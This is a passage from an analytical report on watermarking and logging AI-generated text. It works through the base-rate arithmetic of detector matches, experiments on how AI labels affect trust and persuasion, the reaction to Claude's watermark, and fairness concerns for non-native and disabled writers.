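A platform that only stores model files would find this difficult. It would need a detector for each developer's mark and would have to test every modified version that users upload. It also can't recall files that people have already downloaded. Even if every new model carried a permanent mark, anyone who wanted unmarked prose could keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro.

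A company that runs models for customers is in a much better position to watermark text, because it controls the program that draws each token. It could add SynthID or a similar watermark to any open model without changing the weights. A rule for these companies would cover people who can't run a large model themselves, without affecting researchers who download one to study it. Under current law, a company that offers its own chatbot has to mark the text. The law is less clear when the company only rents out access to a model that customers build into their own products, because the duty falls on whoever provides the finished system. Requiring the company to turn a watermark on by default would fill part of that gap.

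### Whether covering the default tools is enough

Supporters of marking can reply that most people don't try to evade detection and just paste in an answer from the chatbot they already have. Low prices also haven't drawn everyone to open models. Someone who follows these models closely and writes Interconnects still pays for the best closed ones, as do many others.

This reply works well for casual use. Suppose 100 students hand in essays written by participating chatbots, and 90 leave the text unchanged while 10 replace a quarter of the words. With the same detection rates as before, the detector catches 72 of the unchanged essays and about two of the edited ones, so a few careful cheats barely change the total. A school that mainly wants to discourage last-minute copying could find the detector useful.

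Logging and watermarking work badly when the author has a strong reason to hide the use of AI. An organised group that posts fake reviews or political propaganda can use one model for thousands of texts. If it picks an unmarked open model, providers' logs and watermarks will catch none of them, even if they work well on students' writing. The average detection rate across all AI-generated text would hardly reveal this failure.

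People may also use participating providers' tools less once the text can be detected. In OpenAI's survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if its text were detectable and a rival's were not. If 30% of all the text from participating providers moved to unmarked tools, those providers' share in the first illustration would fall from 70% to 49%, and readers could catch 39% of AI-generated text instead of 56%. This estimate is pessimistic because people who use ChatGPT less may still use it for some of their text. OpenAI announced its text watermark only in October 2026, so there has been little time to see how users respond.

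Watermarking therefore seems worth its modest burden if it covers the main chatbots and the companies that host open models. The case for compulsory logs is weaker, because they would store the conversations of everyone who stays with the default tools, while the most determined deceivers can avoid them by downloading an open model. Readers can still use style classifiers to check text from an unmarked open model.

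## What a match proves and how marking affects trust

A school or newsroom that runs a text through a provider's detector gets a short result, such as "watermark found" or "no match". Someone then has to decide what the result means for the person who submitted the text.

### What a match means

A match is evidence that a particular provider's model produced some of the words, but it doesn't show what the model was asked to do. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this".

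Suppose three people submit articles to a magazine. The first asked Claude to write the whole piece. The second wrote the article in Portuguese and had Claude translate it. The third wrote a rough draft and had Claude rework every paragraph. A provenance check could give the same result for all three, although the second author came up with all the ideas in theirs and the third came up with most of them.

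A match may also come from only part of a document. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* reports Anthropic's warning that quoted Claude text can carry the mark into another document. A critic's review that quotes several paragraphs of a chatbot's answer could therefore test positive. UNU's *Provenance, Not Proof* argues that Claude's marking policy is narrower than the transparency milestone described in press coverage.

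A match in an output log can reveal more than a watermark, because the provider may be able to look up the date and the prompt. But if the search returns only "yes", the person who ran it learns no more than they would from a watermark, and can't rule out that someone framed the author by pasting the text into a chatbot.

Neither kind of match shows whether the text is true. Claude can accurately translate a false statement, and people also write false statements without AI.

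### How often a match is right

How reliable a match is depends on what share of the tested texts is AI-generated. Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 texts with a detector that flags 80% of AI-generated texts and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones.

If 2% of a publisher's 10,000 texts are AI-generated, a detector that catches 80% of them flags 160 of those 200. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,800, which is 98 texts. Of the 258 flagged texts, 160, or 62%, are AI-generated. The publisher can't tell from the results which 98 writers were wrongly flagged.

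If 20% of the texts are AI-generated, the same detector correctly flags 1,600 of those 2,000 and wrongly flags 80 of the other 8,000, so 1,600 of its 1,680 flags, or 95%, are right.

In general, if *p* is the share of AI-generated texts, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *a*).

For a watermark, *p* includes only texts from the provider whose detector the publisher uses. If 20% of the texts are AI-generated and a quarter of those come from that provider, *p* is 5%, and 400 of the 495 flagged texts (81%) came from its model.

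A lower false positive rate helps most when AI use is rare. At a rate of 0.1%, about 94% of the flags would be right even if only 2% of the texts were AI-generated. But a provider that sets a stricter threshold to lower the rate will usually miss more marked texts, especially short ones.

Teachers often test an essay because something about it already seems wrong. A match multiplies the odds that the model was involved by *d*/*a*, which is 80 here. If a teacher reasonably thought the chances were even before the test, a match raises them to about 99%. A teacher who runs a whole year's essays through the detector has no reason to suspect any particular essay, and so has to start from the share of students who use the model.

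### Why no match is weak evidence

If 20% of the same 10,000 texts were AI-generated and the detector covered every model in use, it would miss 400 of the 2,000 AI-generated texts and pass 7,920 of the 8,000 human ones. About 5% of the texts without a match would be AI-generated, so the lack of a match would be fairly reassuring.

No detector has that coverage. If participating providers' models wrote 70% of the AI-generated texts, as in the earlier illustration, 880 texts would have no match, and 10% of those would be AI-generated. If people also replaced a quarter of the words and the detection rate fell to 17%, that share would rise to about 18%. The share was 20% before the test, so the publisher would have learned almost nothing.

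The absence of a watermark does not show that a human wrote a text, because there will always be models without watermarks, as Erz (2026) points out in *On AI Text Watermarking*. Yet in the same essay Erz, a text-analysis scholar who admits to simplifying, tells general readers that if a text has no discernible pattern, "we can be reasonably sure" that a human wrote it.

A check that finds no watermark does little to help an accused writer. It makes one provider's marked models a less likely source, but the accuser can still claim the text came from another model.

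### Whether readers believe labelled text less

Readers can't see a watermark, so it affects their trust only if someone checks for it and acts on the result, for example by labelling the text or accusing its author. Most experiments on trust have tested labels.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two online experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first, Americans saw 16 headlines in the style of Facebook posts. Half the headlines were true, and ChatGPT had written half of them. Some participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and others rated their willingness to share them. An AI label lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points on average, while a label reading "False" lowered them by 9.33.

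The AI label had about the same effect on true headlines as on false ones, so it didn't help people tell them apart. It also hurt human-written headlines when the researchers deliberately mislabeled them as AI-generated. Without labels, participants had rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals.

The second experiment tested what people think the label means. Altay and Gilardi told some participants that AI had only improved the clarity and style of the text, and others that it had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. The label had no significant effect on either group's ratings. It lowered ratings when participants read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and by about as much when they got no explanation. People seem to assume that "AI-generated" means nobody supervised the work. The EU's basic label doesn't show how much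 AI was involved either, so readers may make the same assumption about an article that a chatbot only reworded.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a random sample of 3,861 British adults, which represents the public better than volunteers from an online panel. In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC News page. Half saw a version that ended with an AI icon and a sentence saying ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the range. Interest in the policy fell by 3.2% of its range, but support for the policy and general concern about misinformation didn't change.

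Wang and colleagues also gave half the participants a short introduction to generative AI before the article. They expected the introduction to increase the label's effect, but it reduced it. Their estimates imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points without the introduction and 0.08 with it. If unfamiliarity caused much of the reaction to the label, that reaction may have weakened since 2024, when only 58% of people in Britain had heard of ChatGPT.

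In an experiment where more than 400 people judged science posts on social media, an AI label made false posts more credible and correct ones less credible, according to The Debrief. Altay and Gilardi's much larger study did not find this pattern for news headlines, so it may be specific to science posts or to that experiment.

The amount of detail in a disclosure also affects trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no disclosure, a single line about AI use, or a detailed account. It found that only the detailed account lowered readers' trust scores and their rate of subscribing, though about two-thirds of participants preferred it. Both kinds of disclosure led more readers to check the article's sources, which is probably a better response than trusting the article less.

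Direct evidence about news is still scarce. A May 2026 systematic review, *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, found only ten studies of disclosure in journalism, and few of them separated the effect of disclosure from the effect of who wrote the article.

### Whether labels make text less persuasive

People can doubt a text's accuracy and still change their minds after reading it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2024 experiment on this with 1,601 Americans. Each participant gave an opinion on one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after reading an argument for it by GPT-4o. The researchers attributed the argument to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or left it unlabelled.

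The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the persuasive effect. More than nine in ten participants who saw a label believed it, so disbelief in the label doesn't explain the result.

Few participants had firm views on the policies, so a label had a good chance of making a difference. The wording may have weakened the label's effect, since "expert AI model" sounds more impressive than "AI-generated". Older participants' views moved about 3 points less when they thought an AI, rather than a human expert, had written the argument.

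Other research reaches a different conclusion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that people are often more sceptical of a message with an AI label than of the same message attributed to a person. In one study it covers, Teigen and colleagues found that participants judged arguments significantly less persuasive if they thought an AI had written them. But people can rate an argument as unpersuasive and still be moved by it, and Gallegos and colleagues measured the change in opinion directly. Their comparison with unlabelled text is also closer to real life, where human-written articles usually aren't labelled as such.

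These experiments give little reason to expect labels to protect readers from propaganda. A campaign that complied with a labelling rule could probably still persuade about as many people as it would without labels.

### What disclosure costs the writer

Readers may accept a text but still think less of the person who wrote it. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), participants read news, travel advice, health information and jokes, all written by people. When they believed that AI had helped with or done the writing, they felt more negatively about the creator and were less satisfied, but their judgement of the content didn't change.

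Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments on this penalty with more than 5,000 people. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had graded with AI, according to the university news article *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Investors' trust in firms that disclosed AI use in advertisements fell by 18%, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Trust also fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had checked the result.

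*The transparency dilemma* attributes the loss of trust after disclosure to a feeling that using AI for the task isn't legitimate. The loss was smaller among people who like technology and think AI is accurate, but it didn't disappear. Whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory made no difference. Trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the AI use, for example with a detector.

These results suggest a more hostile reaction to light AI use than the headline experiments do. Participants penalised an individual for proofreading with AI, but not a newspaper for letting AI tidy up its text. This may be because people expect a professor or designer to do the work personally, but already see a newspaper article as the product of several people and tools.

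The strongest contrary evidence comes from experiments with real money. In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025), 1,637 people played a game in pairs. One player wrote a short message to win the other's trust, and half the writers could use AI suggestions. The other player then decided how many points, each worth ten cents, to send the writer. The researchers tripled those points, and the writer chose how many to return.

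In the first experiment, the points players sent and the trust they reported did not differ significantly whether they knew a message was written with AI help, knew it was written without it, or had no information either way. In the second, unaided messages earned slightly more points, but disclosure made no difference. Writers with AI help finished faster, so they gained more trust per minute. Purcell and colleagues limit their conclusion mainly to brief, one-off dealings between strangers. The results may be different for a love letter or a professor's feedback.

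AI use seems to have little effect on trust when nobody mentions it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found no significant difference in trust between unlabeled AI-altered posts and human-written ones. The penalty in Schilke and Reimann's experiments therefore probably comes from what people think about AI use rather than from anything they notice in the writing.

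This gives writers a reason to stay silent. Let *D* be the trust a writer loses by disclosing AI use, *E* the larger amount lost if someone else reveals it, and *q* the probability of that happening. A writer who cares only about being trusted will hide it whenever

*q* × *E* < *D*.

If exposure harms a writer twice as much as disclosure, hiding AI use is the better choice for the writer as long as the chance of exposure, *q*, is below 50%. Better detectors could make disclosure more attractive by raising *q*. With current detectors, a writer who rewords the text carefully faces little risk of exposure.

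Students also have to choose whether to declare their use of AI. *Students' intentions to truthfully declare generative AI use in higher education assessment* found in a survey that students who expected a truthful declaration to expose improper use were less inclined to make one. A university that wants honest declarations has to tell students which uses it allows and not mark them down for declaring those uses.

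### What happens to text without a label

If only some AI-generated articles carry a label, readers may assume a person wrote the rest. Researchers studying fact-checks call a similar problem the *implied truth effect*. When platforms mark only some false stories as false, people find the unmarked ones more believable.

For text, the best available test found no such effect. In one version of their first experiment, Altay and Gilardi labelled only half of the AI-generated headlines. Participants rated the unlabelled headlines about the same as did people who saw no labels. In the second experiment, the two groups' ratings differed by 0.04 points on a six-point scale, which could easily have been chance.

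In experiments with images, labelling some AI content made unlabelled content seem more authentic. For *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts in April 2025. Six of the images were real photographs, and AI had generated or altered the other six. The researchers labelled three of the AI images for two groups and none for a third. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two larger experiments with 11,044 people that found the same effect. In these experiments, labels on the images also made people less likely to believe the accompanying news, even when it was true.

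People may care more about whether a photograph is real than about who typed a headline, because a photograph is supposed to show that something happened. That could explain the difference, though nobody seems to have tested both kinds of content in the same experiment. Some extra trust in unlabelled text would be reasonable if labels were common and accurate. In the calculation above, where participating providers covered 70% of AI-generated text, a clean result lowered the chance of AI involvement from 20% to 10%, so readers would be wrong to treat a clean result as proof that no AI was involved.

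Knowing that AI-generated text is around can also make people suspicious of human writing. Jakesch and colleagues showed participants Airbnb profiles that people had written and attributed some of them to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). Researchers call this the *replicant effect*. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes Amazon as such a mixture, where readers can suspect any title and have no way to verify its origin.

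### Dismissing real material as fake

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught doing wrong can claim the evidence is fake, an advantage researchers call the *liar's dividend*. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, considers this excuse a bigger problem than deepfakes, but says it usually fails.

Experiments on whether people dismiss real material as AI-generated have mostly used pictures and video. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI-generated image. Many people who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated. Participants who believed an image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter and to rate the outlet highly, even when the photograph was real. Labels did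 little to correct these mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned the images but not the beliefs, so people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to think its photograph was AI-generated. Altay and Gilardi cite research in which warnings about deepfakes made people more likely to doubt real videos.

There is less evidence for text, but readers are unsure enough for the excuse to be plausible. When Gallegos and colleagues left their AI-written arguments unlabelled, 39% of participants thought a person had written them, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest didn't know.

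Checking for a watermark can't refute someone who falsely claims that AI wrote a document. Suppose a newspaper publishes a leaked memo, and the executive who wrote it says a chatbot made it up. If a detector finds no watermark, the executive can say the memo came from an open-weight model that doesn't watermark its text. If it finds one, perhaps because the executive had asked Claude to polish the memo, the result seems to support the denial even though the memo is genuine. The company's email server records, which show who sent the memo and when, would be far better evidence.

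### The reaction to Claude's watermark

In August 2026, many people first learned that their chatbot would mark its text. On 14 August, Business Insider reported that dozens of users had posted on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026). Business Insider spoke to four of them, including one on a plan that starts at $100 a month. Anthropic said it had not seen a broader trend. The posts and Anthropic's statement are the only evidence on cancellations, and neither shows what share of subscribers cancelled.

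Many of the complaints were about stigma. Ubergizmo's *Claude AI faces wave of cancellations over new invisible watermark feature* (2026) described fears of penalties from universities, employers and corporate clients. Some software engineers worried that clients would doubt who had written their code even if Claude had only checked its syntax. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned that press officers could put an AI signature on their own press releases by using Claude to clean up or translate them.

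Masnick had no sympathy for people who wanted to cheat in secret, but objected that a watermark reduces many kinds of use to a single question, "did this use AI at all", and gives people hostile to any AI use a tool for accusing others. Masnick, who uses AI to review articles but not to write them, also pointed out that the Code of Practice doesn't require marks on text that a model only cleaned up, translated or spellchecked, while Anthropic marks everything.

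Anthropic's main reply was that light proofreading leaves very little of the watermark in a text. This addresses the concern of engineers who use Claude as a syntax checker, but not that of the press officer who needs a translation. Anthropic also said that the watermark has no bearing on who owns a text or is legally responsible for it, though an employer with a strict policy may not care about either.

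IBM's Bergmann argued that a watermark is unlike a scarlet letter because nobody can see it without the provider's detector. Bergmann instead compared it to town elders privately consulting a secret rubric that estimates the probability of guilt. People who worry about unfair accusations may find that no more comforting. Schools can apply for access to Anthropic's detector, so the people who grade a student's work may be able to detect a mark that classmates can't see.

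Bergmann also argued that Google had been marking Gemini's text since 2024 with almost no controversy. This shows that a watermark can exist for years without upsetting users, but outsiders have had little chance to test Gemini's text, so it doesn't show that a match would have no consequences.

No published study seems to have measured how often a Claude watermark has led to a penalty, or how often the penalty was deserved. Experiments by Schilke and Reimann support the fear that exposure damages trust. Masnick's prediction of widespread accusations has not been confirmed, although some platforms have already made it easier to voice suspicion. Axios reported that LinkedIn was testing a "seems like AI slop" button and that the newsletter platform Substack had built in Pangram's detector.

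### Writers who rely on AI for language

Masnick predicted that marking would do the most harm to the people who benefit most from AI writing tools. Someone who speaks English as a second language may use AI to write a letter that an employer will take seriously, and someone with a disability that makes typing painful may dictate notes and have a chatbot turn them into paragraphs. OpenAI said it held back its first watermark partly because of the risk of stigma for non-native speakers.

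Watermarks have one advantage for non-native English speakers: the numbers a watermark detector uses don't depend on how well someone writes English, whereas a style classifier may react to unusual phrasing. If a writer doesn't use the model, the chance of a false match should be about the same for native and non-native speakers, as long as the detector handles repeated phrases properly.

The unfairness arises when people misinterpret correct matches. Suppose a university lets students use Claude to translate their own essays but not to write them. Of 1,000 students, 50 translate, 50 cheat and 900 don't use Claude. With the same detector as before, the university gets matches for 40 translators, 40 cheats and 9 students who didn't use Claude. Only 40 of the 89 matches, or 45%, are for students who broke the rules. Most of the other flagged students wrote their essays in another language first.

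Even with a detection rate of 100% and no false positives, half of the matches would still come from permitted translations. The university therefore has to ask students how they used Claude and look at other evidence, such as a draft in the original language.

A writer with dyslexia who uses Claude only to correct spelling is unlikely to be flagged. If the same writer has Claude rewrite each paragraph for clarity, the text may carry a clear watermark, even though both requests may serve the same need.

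There is little evidence on how evaluators treat these groups. *Students' intentions to truthfully declare generative AI use in higher education assessment* argues that students' fears of a penalty for declaring AI use may have some basis, citing a study of how teachers scored second-language writing. No published study seems to have measured how disclosure or a watermark affects how others judge disabled writers' work.
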